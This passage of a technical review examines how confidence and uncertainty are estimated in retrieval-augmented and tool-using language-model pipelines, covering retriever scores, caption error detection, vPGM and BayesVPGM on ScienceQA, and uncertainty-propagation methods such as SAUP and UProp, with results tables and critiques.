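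A private document collection is easier to handle because the retriever's similarity scores are available, but the entropy still depends on how those scores are converted to probabilities. Suppose five passages have similarities of 0.80, 0.60, 0.58, 0.55 and 0.52. The usual formula, which makes each probability proportional to e raised to the score, gives an entropy of 1.60. That is almost the maximum for five passages, even though one passage clearly leads. Multiplying the scores by 20 first lowers the entropy to 0.21. The choice of multiplier therefore determines how much the retriever's uncertainty adds to the total.

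CONFLARE, a method that Lin and colleagues describe, uses similarity scores without turning them into entropy. It uses questions whose supporting passage is known to find a similarity threshold that most of those passages exceed. For a new question, it keeps every passage above the threshold. If the new questions resemble the old ones, it keeps the supporting passage for a chosen share of them, such as 90%. This guarantee doesn't mean that 90% of the retained passages are useful, and it can weaken when the documents or questions change.

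Perez-Beltrachini and Lapata (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification in Retrieval Augmented Question Answering*, trained a small model to predict whether a passage would help a particular language model. They had the language model answer each training question from one passage at a time. They then scored the passage's usefulness by averaging the answer's correctness (0 or 1) and how strongly the passage supported the answer (from 0 to 1). At test time, the small model scored each of five retrieved passages, and they used the highest score as the confidence in the final answer.

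On SQuAD, a text-only set of questions about Wikipedia, this score had an AUROC of 0.79 with the language model Gemma2-9B, compared with 0.64 for semantic entropy. On questions about things that don't exist, the AUROCs were 0.81 and 0.59. The score needs only one quick pass over each passage, whereas semantic entropy needed ten sampled answers.

However, the small model needs labeled questions, and Perez-Beltrachini and Lapata trained a separate small model for each language model and almost every dataset. When they trained it on SQuAD and tested it on WebQuestions, the AUROC was 0.57, compared with 0.70 after training on WebQuestions itself. When tested on TriviaQA, the version trained on SQuAD did no worse than the one trained on TriviaQA itself. The small model can also score a passage highly for having similar wording to the question, even if the passage isn't useful evidence. For one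 question about a magazine, it gave high scores to passages that shared many words with the question but described other magazines, and Gemma2-9B named the wrong magazine.

A usefulness score like this should not go into the entropy sum, because entropy doesn't distinguish a passage that is almost certainly useful from one that is almost certainly useless. The entropy of "useful or not" is 0.10 nats whether the passage has a 98% or a 2% chance of being useful. The pipeline should use the probability itself instead.

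### Getting an uncertainty score from captions

One way to estimate a captioner's uncertainty is to sample several captions and group them by meaning. If seven captions out of ten mention a jump rope, two mention scissors and one mentions a cable, the estimated entropy is 0.80, as in the earlier example. Like any method based on resampling, this one misses mistakes that the captioner makes every time.

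Higher semantic entropy in captions doesn't always mean a less reliable answer, either. *HIVE* (2026) studied vision-language models that received captions with invented details. On datasets that included everyday photographs and plant diseases, the captions that led to correct answers had higher semantic entropy than those that led to wrong ones. The paper suggests that the varied details gave the models more interpretations to consider. Every caption in this comparison contained invented details, so the result doesn't show whether entropy can separate accurate captions from inaccurate ones.

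A second model can also compare the caption with the image. Saito, Shinoda and colleagues (2026), in *HalDec-Bench*, tested this on about 104,000 sentences that people had labeled as correct or incorrect. Most of the sentences came from captions by various vision-language models. Each checking model saw an image and one sentence, and most gave a score from 0 to 100 for how well the two matched.

| Checking model | Average AUROC | On GPT-5's captions | On Gemini 3 Pro's captions |
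|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP | 0.526 | 0.501 | 0.520 |
| TripletCLIP | 0.520 | 0.526 | 0.513 |
| GPT-5 | 0.779 | 0.698 | 0.604 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.798 | 0.758 | 0.542 |

BLIP and TripletCLIP, small models for matching images with text, did little better than chance. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro were much better on average but had more trouble with captions from strong models, whose errors are often subtle. GPT-5's captions contained an error in 6.5% of sentences, compared with 26.6% for the weaker captioner ShareGPT.

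Each of the two strong models checked its own captions less well than the other model did. A pipeline may therefore do better with a checker from a different developer, though two models are too few to be sure. A checker this capable could also answer many questions directly from the picture, so using one makes most sense when a system stores captions for later use.

CLIPScore takes less computation. It measures how similar an image and a caption are after a model has turned both into lists of numbers. In *A Conformal Risk Control Framework for Granular Word Assessment and Uncertainty Calibration*, Gomes, Martins and Zerva (2025) produced a distribution of scores by repeatedly hiding random parts of the image and random words in the caption. If the score tends to rise when a word is hidden, that word probably doesn't match the image.

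They set a threshold for flagging words so that about 20% of the flags would be false alarms, and the rate on new captions was very close to that. But the method missed many errors. In captions where one object had been replaced with a similar one, such as a dog with a cat, it found the incorrect word 40% of the time with a smaller model and 51% with a larger one. Also, the spread of the scores measures uncertainty about the similarity score, not about the caption.

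The captioner's internal state may help identify some errors that its stated confidence misses. *CLOSE* (2026) examines cases in which a vision-language model mentions an object that isn't in the image and, when asked whether the object is there, gives "yes" a probability of at least 0.5. A scorer that uses the model's internal state placed 68% to 82% of these errors among the 35% of mentions it rated riskiest, compared with 17% to 29% of real objects with a "yes" probability above 0.5. These figures come from the data used to develop the method, which requires access to the captioner's internal state.

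## Can a model lower its confidence by checking whether its evidence fits?

Adding a tool's uncertainty to the model's requires a score that many captioners and search engines don't supply. A simpler approach is to have the language model judge the evidence by reading it. The solution generator already receives the question, caption, detected text and search results, so it can be prompted to check whether they fit together before it gives a confidence. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *BayesAgent* on ScienceQA, using the outputs of Chameleon's tools. They first posted the work in 2024 as *Verbalized Probabilistic Graphical Modeling*, and they call the method vPGM.

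### Questions about the evidence

A probabilistic graphical model is a set of uncertain quantities with arrows that show which depend on which. Some of the quantities are latent variables, which nobody observes directly, such as whether a search result is relevant to the question. Researchers normally choose the variables and estimate the probabilities from data. In vPGM, language models do both in ordinary language.

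Huang and colleagues first asked GPT-4 to list latent variables that a science expert would consider when evaluating an answer. They gave it a description of the task, some example questions with answers, and constraints such as a maximum of four variables. In one example, GPT-4 proposed the relevance of the caption and other inputs (Z₁), the quality of the outside knowledge (Z₂), the clarity of the question (Z₃) and the logical support for each option (Z₄).

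A second prompt asked how these variables depend on each other. GPT-4 made clarity depend on relevance and knowledge quality, and logical support depend on knowledge quality and clarity. With X for the question and all the evidence, this gives

```
P(Z₁, Z₂, Z₃, Z₄ | X) = P(Z₁ | X) · P(Z₂ | X) · P(Z₃ | Z₁, Z₂, X) · P(Z₄ | Z₂, Z₃, X)
```

The answer Y then depends on Z₄. GPT-4 turned this structure into a prompt for a cheaper model, which answers the questions. The structure stays the same for the whole task, and only the probabilities change between questions.

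A shorter prompt with two variables has three steps. The model first rates how relevant the retrieved knowledge is to the question. It then compares the detected text and the caption with the question to find discrepancies. Finally, it gives each answer option a probability.

Huang and colleagues illustrate this with a question about which of two solutions has a higher concentration of pink particles. The options are neither, Solution A and Solution B. The captioner described the picture as "a close up picture of a wii game controller", and there was no detected text, background knowledge or search result. Chameleon, modified to state a probability, answered "neither" with 85% confidence, averaged over three samples. In the first vPGM sample, GPT-3.5 rated both latent variables at 0.2, noted that the caption was irrelevant and gave each option a probability of one third.

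That first sample is a sensible response to useless evidence. But vPGM averages three samples, which gave 0.522 for B and 0.239 for each of the others, so the other two samples must have given B about 0.62 on average. B is correct, but nothing in the evidence favours Solution B over Solution A, so the right answer was probably luck. The final confidence of 0.522 was much better than 0.85 but still higher than the evidence justified.

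In a real graphical model, the ratings of the evidence would enter the answer's probability through a formula:

```
P(Y | X) = Σ over Z of P(Y | Z) · P(Z | X)
```

Suppose the evidence has a 20% chance of being relevant. If it is relevant, B has a probability of 0.9, and if it isn't, the three options are equally likely. The probability of B is then 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.333, or about 0.45.

vPGM never does this calculation. The model writes its ratings of the evidence and then writes a probability for each option, and only the option probabilities go into the average. A rating of 0.2 can influence them because the model reads its own earlier text as it continues, but nothing makes them consistent with it. The "Bayesian inference" is an imitation in words, as the method's name suggests.

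The meaning of some ratings is also unclear. The two-variable prompt asks how likely discrepancies are, so an irrelevant caption should get a high number. In the particle example, the model gave an irrelevant caption 0.2 and described this as the probability that the variable "accurately" reflects the difference in meaning. This would be a serious fault if the ratings were used in a formula, but they aren't, so the written comments may matter more than the numbers.

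A check of this kind can find evidence that doesn't fit, but it may miss false evidence that seems plausible. In the jump-rope question, the detected text reads "jump rope" and the caption mentions scissors, so the second step could catch the conflict. The kite caption would be harder to catch because it fits a question about an object's properties. The plausible false answers that Yang, Song and colleagues planted in search results would be just as hard to catch.

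vPGM calls no extra tools. The data that Huang and colleagues released with their code already contain every tool's output, so all the samples for a question use the same caption and search results. The added cost comes from generating several responses per question, each of which includes the written checks. In the GPT-3.5 experiments, there were three responses at a temperature of 0.2, a low setting at which samples tend to be similar.

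### Adding the samples' votes

Each vPGM sample gives an answer and a set of probabilities. The basic method averages the probabilities but doesn't separately use how often each answer came up. An extension, BayesVPGM, combines the probabilities with those frequencies.

It uses a Dirichlet distribution, which describes uncertainty about a set of probabilities that add up to 1. The parameters of this distribution act like votes that the options had before any sampling. BayesVPGM gives option k a starting vote of λpₖ, where pₖ is the probability that vPGM assigned to it and λ is a positive number. It then adds nₖ, the number of samples that chose the option. With n samples in total, the final probability is

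```
πₖ = (nₖ + λpₖ) / (n + λ)
```

Suppose three samples answer B, B and C, the model's probabilities are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3, and λ is 2.

| | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Votes from the samples | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Starting votes (2 × model probability) | 0.2 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 2 |
| Sum | 0.2 | 3.2 | 1.6 | 5 |
| **Final probability** | **0.04** | **0.64** | **0.32** | **1** |

The formula is a weighted average of the vote shares from self-consistency and the model's stated probabilities. The vote shares get a weight of n/(n + λ), or 60% here, and the stated probabilities get the other 40%. With λ near zero, only the votes count, and B gets 0.67. With a very large λ, only the stated probabilities count, and B gets 0.60.

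For this reason, BayesVPGM can never assign an option a probability below the lower of its two inputs. If all three samples choose B and the stated probability is 0.6, the result with λ = 2 is 0.84. If all the samples choose B because of the same false caption and the stated probability is 0.95, no value of λ can bring the confidence below 0.95. When the samples agree on an answer, the extension can raise a stated probability that is too low, but it depends on the earlier checks to lower one that is too high.

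The derivation also treats the votes as independent draws and the stated probabilities as a belief formed before the votes. In practice, both come from the same responses. A response that gives B a probability of 0.8 will almost always vote for B, so the votes add less information than the formula assumes.

Huang and colleagues choose λ automatically, using questions with known answers. They minimize

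```
loss = cross-entropy + β · (1/K) · Σ over options j of | π̄ⱼ − ȳⱼ |
```

Cross-entropy is the average of −ln(probability given to the correct option), so it penalizes confident mistakes heavily. In the second term, π̄ⱼ is the average probability the system gives option j over a batch of questions, and ȳⱼ is the share of those questions on which j is correct. K is the number of options, and β sets the term's weight. A standard numerical optimizer then finds the best λ.

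The second term is meant to improve calibration, but it can miss overconfidence on multiple-choice questions. Suppose every question has two options, A is correct half the time, and a system picks A half the time and gives 95% to whichever option it picks. Its average probability for A is 0.5, the same as A's actual frequency, so the term is zero even if the system is right on only 60% of the questions. ECE would detect the overconfidence because it groups answers by confidence, but Huang and colleagues removed the groups to make the term easier to optimize. On ScienceQA, most of any improvement in calibration probably comes from cross-entropy.

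They also present a theorem that links this kind of training to calibration, but it requires a function flexible enough to fit its probabilities to the data. BayesVPGM adjusts only λ, one number that applies to every question, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that its confidence will be calibrated.

### Results on ScienceQA

The released data contain 1,005 validation questions and 2,563 of ScienceQA's 4,241 test questions. The main results use Llama3-8B, a small open model from 2024. The table shows ECE in percentage points.

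| System | Accuracy | ECE × 100 |
|---|---|---|
| No tools | 84.63% | 8.96 |
| Chameleon | 85.29% | 9.62 |
| Chameleon, three samples | 85.17% | 8.65 |
| vPGM, three variables | 86.38% | 1.67 |
| BayesVPGM, three variables | 86.38% | 1.05 |

vPGM reduced ECE by about seven points compared with Chameleon's three-sample version, which also averages over repeated responses. Averaging alone therefore doesn't explain the improvement. Accuracy rose slightly as well, by 31 questions out of 2,563.

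Almost all of the reduction came from the prompt. BayesVPGM lowered ECE by only another 0.62, which means little because both versions of vPGM score within the range typical of a perfectly calibrated system. Even that system would have an ECE above zero on a finite test, because the share of right answers in each confidence group varies by chance. With 86% accuracy on 2,563 questions, its ECE would typically be between about 0.5 and 1.7, depending on how its answers were spread over ten groups.

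The table is weak evidence that tools cause overconfidence. Adding Chameleon's tools raised ECE by only 0.66, about the size of the random error in an accuracy figure from a test of this size. But in the earlier experiments with GPT-3.5, the method without tools had the highest ECE, 19.69, and Huang and colleagues report that Chameleon's was much lower. They suggest that search results and captions can improve confidence estimates.

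Tools also changed the number of questions Llama answered correctly by only 17. Llama without tools was slightly more accurate on these questions than the much larger GPT-4 without tools was on the full test set in 2023. The subset may be easier, or ScienceQA questions may have been in Llama's training data. In either case, most of Llama's right answers probably didn't depend on the tools, which makes this a poor test of what happens when the tools fail. Fewer than half of ScienceQA's questions have images, so about 500 or more of the 2,563 questions must have had no caption to check.

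These results show that vPGM brought confidence closer to accuracy, but not that it lowered confidence on the right questions. If Chameleon was overconfident in every group, its average confidence was about 95%. vPGM's average confidence was within 1.67 points of its accuracy, so it was at most 88%. A prompt that made the model slightly more cautious on every question could produce that drop even if the model detected no bad captions. Reporting 86% for every answer would also give an ECE close to zero. AUROC, or a comparison of confidence on questions with good and bad evidence, would help show whether vPGM responded to bad evidence or only lowered confidence overall.

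The vPGM prompt also changes more than one thing. It asks for a probability for every option, while the Chameleon example that Huang and colleagues print gives one only for the chosen answer. Having to divide 100% among three options could reduce overconfidence even if the prompt never mentioned the evidence. A good control would keep the option probabilities and remove the questions about relevance and discrepancies.

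Huang and colleagues varied the number of latent variables in a small experiment with 102 questions, but their version with no variables was Chameleon itself, so the experiment doesn't separate the effects of the two changes.

| Latent variables | Accuracy | ECE × 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (Chameleon) | 77.45% | 9.68 |
| 2 | 80.39% | 8.34 |
| 4 | 75.49% | 5.25 |

The sample of 102 questions is too small to support the paper's reading of these results as a trade-off between accuracy and calibration. The best and worst accuracies differ by five questions, and even a perfectly calibrated system could easily have an ECE of 3 to 10 on a sample this size.

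In the GPT-3.5 experiments, the model tended to give its answer a lower probability when it rated its evidence as poor, which is what the prompt is supposed to achieve. The rank correlation between a rating and the probability of the chosen answer was 0.49 for the first variable and 0.41 for the second (1 would mean that they rank questions identically). These correlations measure only the model's consistency with itself, so a model whose ratings were inaccurate could show the same correlation.

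Huang and colleagues also tried vPGM on an open-ended task, in which a model checks a doctor's use of medical terms during a conversation with a patient. They measured how closely the model's feedback matched feedback written by people, which tests the quality of the text but not the model's confidence estimates. On finding errors, vPGM scored 76.3 for similarity in meaning, compared with 72.4 for the best earlier prompting method and 90.5 for people.

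### Deliberately mismatched evidence

A second experiment comes closer to testing whether the model notices bad evidence. A-OKVQA contains questions about photographs that take outside knowledge to answer, along with rationales, which are short written explanations of the answers. Huang and colleagues shuffled the rationales so that some questions got another question's explanation, then checked whether vPGM detected the mismatches.

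It detected 87% of them, but it also flagged 22% of the cases in which the rationale was correct. ECE fell by 1.90 points, from 11.75 to 9.85, compared with a fall of about seven points on ScienceQA. The gain was therefore far smaller when misinformation was known to be present, the situation vPGM is designed for. The two experiments use different questions, so the comparison is rough, but it adds to the doubt about whether detecting bad evidence explains the ScienceQA result.

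One printed example suggests why good detection might not lead to good calibration. The question is what setting the animals in a photograph prefer, with the options desert, tropical, savannah and tundra. The caption is "Two giraffes and other animals at a zoo", and the mismatched rationale is "The man is wearing a sailor hat." Chameleon, with three samples, chose tropical with 42.5% confidence. vPGM chose savannah, the correct answer, but with only 28.5% confidence, barely above the 25% expected from guessing.

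The paper presents the low confidence as a success because vPGM detected that the rationale was irrelevant. But the caption was accurate, and knowing that the animals are giraffes is enough to be fairly sure about the savannah. In the first sample, the model rated the caption-related variable at 0.15 because the caption didn't mention the animals' preferred habitat. The model was right to discount the rationale, but it lowered its confidence too far given the good evidence in the caption. If this happened often, vPGM would replace some of the overconfidence it removed with underconfidence, which ECE also counts as error.

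False alarms would matter more in a pipeline whose evidence is usually good. About 80% of vPGM's flags are correct when half of the rationales are mismatched, but when only 10% are mismatched, about 70% of its flags are false alarms. In that case, it correctly flags 8.7% of all cases and wrongly flags 19.8%. A system that sharply lowered its confidence after every flag would then be too cautious most of the times it did so.

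The experiment's errors are also easy to detect. A sentence about a sailor hat has nothing to do with giraffes, so a model can reject it without knowing anything about the photograph. Real captions and search results often go wrong in ways that still fit the question, such as a caption that names a similar object or a page about a different desert. Because Huang and colleagues corrupted only rationales, the 87% is weak evidence of how often vPGM would catch mistakes in captions or search results.

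### Tests by other researchers

The closest independent test uses only text. In *Diagnostic Analysis for Large Language Model Reasoning*, Liu, Fu and Wu (2026) adapted vPGM to MuSiQue, a set of questions that each require two to four linked facts. They compared seven ways of estimating confidence on 2,417 questions, using Llama-3.1-70B. The table shows four of these methods.

| Method | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE × 100 | Brier score |
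|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence after reasoning | 48.7% | 0.686 | 27.1 | 0.297 |
| vPGM adaptation | 43.9% | 0.622 | 23.5 | 0.295 |
| Self-consistency, ten samples with reasoning | 57.2% | 0.766 | 16.1 | 0.220 |
| Network calculated from samples | 56.8% | 0.795 | 20.6 | 0.225 |

The vPGM adaptation had the lowest AUROC of all seven methods, and its confidence in wrong answers overlapped heavily with its confidence in right ones. Its ECE was lower than that of ordinary stated confidence, although its accuracy was five points lower. If both methods were overconfident at every level, average confidence was about 67% for the vPGM adaptation and about 76% for stated confidence.

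This is the pattern we would expect if vPGM mainly made the model more cautious in general. But it isn't a replication of the ScienceQA result, because these questions have open-ended answers, whereas Huang and colleagues used multiple choice. The supporting paragraphs were also always among those supplied to the model, so missing evidence couldn't be the problem. The adaptation may be less effective than the original, because prompts designed for captions and search results don't transfer directly to chains of facts.

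The last method in the table does the arithmetic that vPGM leaves to the language model. It splits each question into smaller ones, estimates the answer probabilities for each by sampling, and combines them with a formula outside the model. It had the best AUROC with Llama-3.1-70B, though not the best ECE, and when the model was Qwen3-32B it didn't improve on self-consistency. It also had the advantage of using MuSiQue's own correct breakdown of each question, which a real pipeline wouldn't have.

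Liu and colleagues also tested whether describing the dependencies in a prompt, as vPGM does, improves results. A prompt with the correct sub-questions and the arrows between them had an AUROC of 0.764, almost the same as self-consistency without this information. On 446 questions for which Llama had generated some wrong arrows, replacing the correct arrows in the prompt with the wrong ones hardly changed the quality of the answers. The formula-based method was affected more, and its average overlap with the correct answers fell from 65.7% to 59.9%. The exact structure that GPT-4 proposes for vPGM may therefore matter little, because it only guides the text the model writes. However, the graphs in these tests describe steps in an argument, whereas vPGM's describe the quality of the evidence.

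*DirEAG* (Xu, Zhu and Gao, 2026) presents a later method that resembles BayesVPGM more closely, since it also uses a Dirichlet distribution to combine stated confidence with repeated answers. The model gives an answer and a confidence in response to each of five prompts, which range from cautious to confident. The method learns how much weight to give each prompt and adds a vote for the possibility that none of the answers is right. This vote is useful for open-ended questions, where all the sampled answers may be wrong. Finally, the method rescales the resulting confidence using questions with known answers.

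Xu and colleagues tested three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on three text-only sets of math problems, without tools. DirEAG had a lower ECE than a simple average of the stated confidences in all nine combinations of model and problem set. They also ran a control that the BayesVPGM evaluation lacks, which ignores the stated confidences, counts how often each answer came up and applies the same kind of final rescaling. The control had a lower ECE than DirEAG in four of the nine combinations and a slightly higher one in several others.

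The rescaling step mattered far more. With Qwen2.5-7B on GSM8K, DirEAG's ECE was 42.8 before rescaling and 2.8 after, while the answers and their ranking stayed the same. A method can therefore reach an ECE as low as vPGM's without judging the evidence better. Rescaling Chameleon's three-sample confidence on the 1,005 validation questions would make it a much stronger competitor to vPGM than the unadjusted version in the ScienceQA table.

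## How can uncertainty be carried through a chain of searches?

vPGM has a model judge its evidence once, after all the tools have run. An agent that searches in a loop makes many choices before that point, and some of them leave signs of doubt. The plan may change when the model writes it again, the wording of a query may have been improbable, or the results may not match the query. Uncertainty propagation carries such signals forward into the confidence in the final answer. The main methods differ in how they combine the signals, and nearly all the tests use text only.

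### When any failed step counts as a failed answer

The simplest rule is to treat an answer as unreliable if any step behind it is unreliable. *Bayesian Uncertainty Propagation for Agentic RAG Pipelines* (Donaldson, Walker and colleagues, 2026) tested this rule on a text-only pipeline with three modules. A planner chooses what to look up, an evaluator checks whether the text retrieved from Wikipedia is sufficient, and a generator writes the answer.

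Donaldson and colleagues give each module an uncertainty score. For the planner and the evaluator, they sample the module's output again, turn each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measure how far the new samples are from the output the pipeline used. For the generator, they use a self-check called P(True), in which they ask the model whether it is sure of its answer and take the probability of "yes" as its confidence.

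A Bayesian network, which is a graphical model with a table of probabilities for each variable, combines the three scores. Its final node, "Overall", has a table with eight rows, one for each combination of working and failed modules. The answer counts as reliable only in the row where all three modules work. If the modules fail independently, this is the product rule:

```
P(overall OK) = P(planner OK) × P(evaluator OK) × P(generator OK)
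```

Donaldson and colleagues used 200 HotpotQA questions that require information from multiple pages and 200 yes-or-no questions from StrategyQA. The StrategyQA questions, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop, don't state the steps needed to answer them.

| Questions and model | Planner AUROC | Evaluator AUROC | Generator AUROC | Network AUROC | Generator ECE | Network ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
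| HotpotQA, GPT-3.5-Turbo | 0.621 | 0.612 | 0.699 | 0.716 | 0.250 | 0.138 |
| HotpotQA, GPT-4.1-Nano | 0.592 | 0.537 | 0.715 | 0.724 | 0.274 | 0.112 |
| StrategyQA, GPT-3.5-Turbo | 0.414 | 0.480 | 0.588 | 0.559 | 0.370 | 0.481 |
| StrategyQA, GPT-4.1-Nano | 0.470 | 0.468 | 0.621 | 0.608 | 0.423 | 0.494 |

On HotpotQA, the network separated right answers from wrong ones slightly better than the generator's score did, but the gains were less than 0.02 and could easily be due to chance with 200 questions. On StrategyQA, the network did slightly worse than the generator, and its calibration was very poor.

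On StrategyQA, the planner's and evaluator's scores were no better than chance, but the rule gives them the same influence as every other module's scores. Suppose the generator gives a right answer 0.8 and a wrong answer 0.6, while the planner's uninformative scores happen to be 0.6 for the right answer and 0.9 for the wrong one. Multiplying the scores gives 0.48 for the right answer and 0.54 for the wrong one, so the wrong answer ranks higher.

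Multiplication also explains much of the difference in calibration. A product of probabilities can't be higher than its lowest factor, so the network can only lower the generator's confidence. This helps when the generator is overconfident but makes calibration worse when it is underconfident. Donaldson and colleagues report that P(True) gave low confidence to a wide range of answers. This was a serious mistake on StrategyQA, and the network made it worse by lowering the confidence further. With GPT-3.5-Turbo, the network's Brier score was 0.483, almost twice the 0.25 that a constant confidence of 50% would get.

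The pipeline was much less accurate on HotpotQA, so low confidence was closer to its actual accuracy. Donaldson and colleagues conclude that propagation works best when uncertainty builds up over several steps. But a rule that always gives low confidence will also look well calibrated on questions that a pipeline usually gets wrong, and two sets of questions aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

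The rule also assumes that a pipeline never recovers from a failure. If the planner makes a poor plan but the search still finds the right page, the network counts the answer as a failure. When the evaluator requests more evidence, the network uses only the scores from the last accepted attempt, so it does not record how many attempts failed or whether a later one corrected the problem.

Donaldson and colleagues suggest that the pessimism could be useful in safety-critical work such as planning maintenance for offshore wind turbines, where a missed error may do more harm than a false alarm. But users can get the same caution from confidence estimates that aren't too low, by accepting only answers above a high threshold.

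They propose a softer rule called a noisy-OR, which they haven't tested. In its usual form, each module has a weight w between 0 and 1 for how often its failure ruins the answer:

```
P(overall OK) = (1 − w₁f₁) × (1 − w₂f₂) × (1 − w₃f₃)
```

Here f is the module's probability of failure. If the planner has a 50% chance of failing, a weight of 1 multiplies the overall confidence by 0.5, as the current rule does, while a weight of 0.1 multiplies it by 0.95. Weights would account for the chance that the pipeline recovers from a module's failure, and would reduce the influence of uninformative scores, but learning them would require questions with known answers.

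*PropUQ-MAS* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives a related rule for branching pipelines, which comes closest to fitting a pipeline with separate search and caption branches. A module's total uncertainty is r = 1 − (1 − u) × Π(1 − αₚrₚ), where u is its own uncertainty, rₚ is the uncertainty of input p, and αₚ is how far the module reports accepting that input. In one example, a module with an own uncertainty of 0.10 relied on two wrong inputs, and the rule raised its total uncertainty to 0.469. Liu and colleagues tested the method on mathematics, medical and coding questions, without search or images. The rule treats errors in different branches as independent, which is doubtful if a search query comes from the caption.

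### Giving more weight to steps that go off course

*SAUP* also gives steps different weights, but it bases them on how well the search is going. Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *SAUP*, designed it for agents that repeat a cycle of writing a thought, taking an action such as a search, and reading the result. A later version appeared as *Uncertainty Propagation on LLM Agent* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025). For N steps, the formula is

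```
U(agent) = √( (1/N) × Σ (Wᵢ × Uᵢ)² )
```

Uᵢ is the model's uncertainty at step i, calculated from the probabilities of the tokens in its thought and action, and Wᵢ is the step's weight. Squaring the terms gives a few very uncertain steps more influence than they would have in an ordinary average.

The weights depend on how far the agent's thoughts, actions and results have moved from the question, and on how poorly a result matches the action that produced it. A small language model trained on questions about text passages calculates both distances. If a query about the number of species in Death Valley returned a page about hotels, the second distance should be large.

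In the simplest version, the weight is the sum of the two distances. The learned version uses a hidden Markov model, which assumes that each step is in one of three unobserved states (on course, moderately off course or far off course) and that the state changes between steps with fixed probabilities. People label the steps of some training runs with these states, and the model learns which distances usually go with each. For a new run, it estimates the states from the distances and uses them to set the weights.

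Suppose an agent takes three steps, each with an uncertainty of 0.2. With equal weights of 1, the total is 0.2. If the second search returns irrelevant text and gets a weight of 3, the total rises to 0.38, even though the model's uncertainty at each step is still 0.2.

The table shows AUROC on HotpotQA, StrategyQA and MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects. All three are text-only. Searches used Wikipedia for HotpotQA and StrategyQA, and Google for MMLU.

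| Questions and model | Best method using only the final step | All steps, equal weights | Weights from distances alone | Learned weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, Llama-3-8B | 0.702 | 0.717 | 0.762 | 0.771 |
| HotpotQA, Llama-3-70B | 0.669 | 0.728 | 0.726 | 0.755 |
| HotpotQA, GPT-4o | 0.772 | 0.782 | 0.773 | 0.778 |
| StrategyQA, Llama-3-8B | 0.599 | 0.584 | 0.755 | 0.787 |
| StrategyQA, Llama-3-70B | 0.610 | 0.629 | 0.809 | 0.783 |
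| StrategyQA, GPT-4o | 0.710 | 0.723 | 0.806 | 0.809 |
| MMLU, Llama-3-8B | 0.555 | 0.624 | 0.660 | 0.669 |
| MMLU, Llama-3-70B | 0.605 | 0.615 | 0.619 | 0.638 |
| MMLU, GPT-4o | 0.610 | 0.612 | 0.624 | 0.626 |

Learned weights raised AUROC over the best final-step method by 0.10 to 0.19 on StrategyQA, 0.01 to 0.09 on HotpotQA and 0.02 to 0.11 on MMLU. The gains were smallest with GPT-4o, the strongest model.

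Learning weights from the hand-labeled steps raised AUROC only slightly, from 0.726 with the distances alone to 0.735, averaged over the nine rows. Zhao and colleagues nevertheless describe the learned version as clearly better. They also acknowledge that labeling is slow and costly and that the labels may contain errors. A pipeline without labeled runs could use the distances alone and probably lose little.

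Because the formula multiplies the model's uncertainty at each step by a weight, the weight has little effect when that uncertainty is low. For example, a weight of 3 raises an uncertainty of 0.01 only to 0.03. An irrelevant search result therefore has a large effect only if the model's uncertainty about its own words was also high.

### Uncertainty inherited from earlier decisions

An agent can be certain about each step and still be likely to give a different answer next time. Suppose a question mentions a name that two people share, and the model is equally likely to search for either person. The two queries reliably lead to different answers. Within a single run, the answer looks certain because the agent has already chosen the query, but across runs each answer appears about half the time.

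Duan, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2025), in *UProp*, separate these two sources of uncertainty. Intrinsic uncertainty is what remains about the current decision once all the earlier decisions are known. Extrinsic uncertainty comes from the earlier decisions. For decision y(t) at step t and question x,

```
H( y(t) | x ) = H( y(t) | y(1), …, y(t−1), x )
                + Σ over i < t of I( y(t) ; y(i) | y(i+1), …, y(t−1), x )
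```

The first term on the right is intrinsic uncertainty, and the sum is extrinsic uncertainty. I stands for mutual information, which measures how much learning one quantity would reduce uncertainty about another. In the shared-name example, the answer's intrinsic uncertainty is zero and its extrinsic uncertainty is ln 2, or about 0.69.

Calculating the sum exactly would mean exploring every path the agent could take, and the number of paths grows exponentially with each step. UProp instead samples ten complete runs. At every step of each run, the model writes ten possible decisions, and the agent continues with one of them. UProp then estimates the uncertainty inherited from the previous step as

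```
inherited ≈ −log( Σ K( distance between sample n and the decision taken ) )
```

The sum covers the samples from the previous step, and K is a function that shrinks as a sample's distance from the agent's decision grows. The farther the samples were from that decision, the more uncertainty carries over. UProp adds this carried-over uncertainty to the intrinsic uncertainty and adjusts for the number of steps, so that long runs don't look uncertain just because they are long.

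This estimate never uses the later decision, so it measures how much the earlier samples varied but not whether the variation affected that decision. It measures variation by comparing the samples' wording. If the model phrases a query in ten different ways and every version finds the same page, UProp counts inherited uncertainty that has no effect on the answer. It will also count little uncertainty when two queries differ by one word, even if they find different pages.

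Duan and colleagues prove that the estimate approaches the true value with enough samples if similar earlier decisions lead to similar later ones. They consider this assumption mild, but it can easily fail for a search engine, since changing one name in a query can change all the results.

The method takes a lot of computation. A five-step task needs 10 × 5 × 10 = 500 sampled decisions, and the agent carries out 50 of them. Duan and colleagues found that UProp usually still outperformed the other methods with fewer samples.

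Across five models, UProp's average AUROC on StrategyQA was 0.628, compared with 0.593 for the best alternative, which averaged ordinary entropy over the steps. On Linux terminal tasks, the averages were 0.771 and 0.748. Removing extrinsic uncertainty lowered AUROC on the terminal tasks by 4 to 7 points, so variation among the samples was useful even if it is a rough substitute for mutual information.

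For HotpotQA, Donaldson and colleagues quote UProp scores of 0.747 with GPT-3.5-Turbo and 0.719 with GPT-4.1-Nano. Their own network scored 0.716 and 0.724 with the same models. The scores come from separate experiments, so the comparison is rough, but UProp's extra sampling doesn't appear to have given it a large advantage.

### Changing the search to test the answer

Another approach reruns the search under altered conditions and checks whether the answer stays the same. *Uncertainty Quantification for Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning* (Soudani, Zamani and Hasibi, 2026) introduces this method as retrieval-augmented reasoning consistency (R2C).

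The agent first answers the question normally. R2C then produces further runs, ten in the main tests, and makes one change in each. It chooses among three changes at random:

- It rewrites a search query and keeps the reasoning that led to it.
- It has the model treat the information found so far as unhelpful, irrelevant or misleading, and write a new query on that basis.
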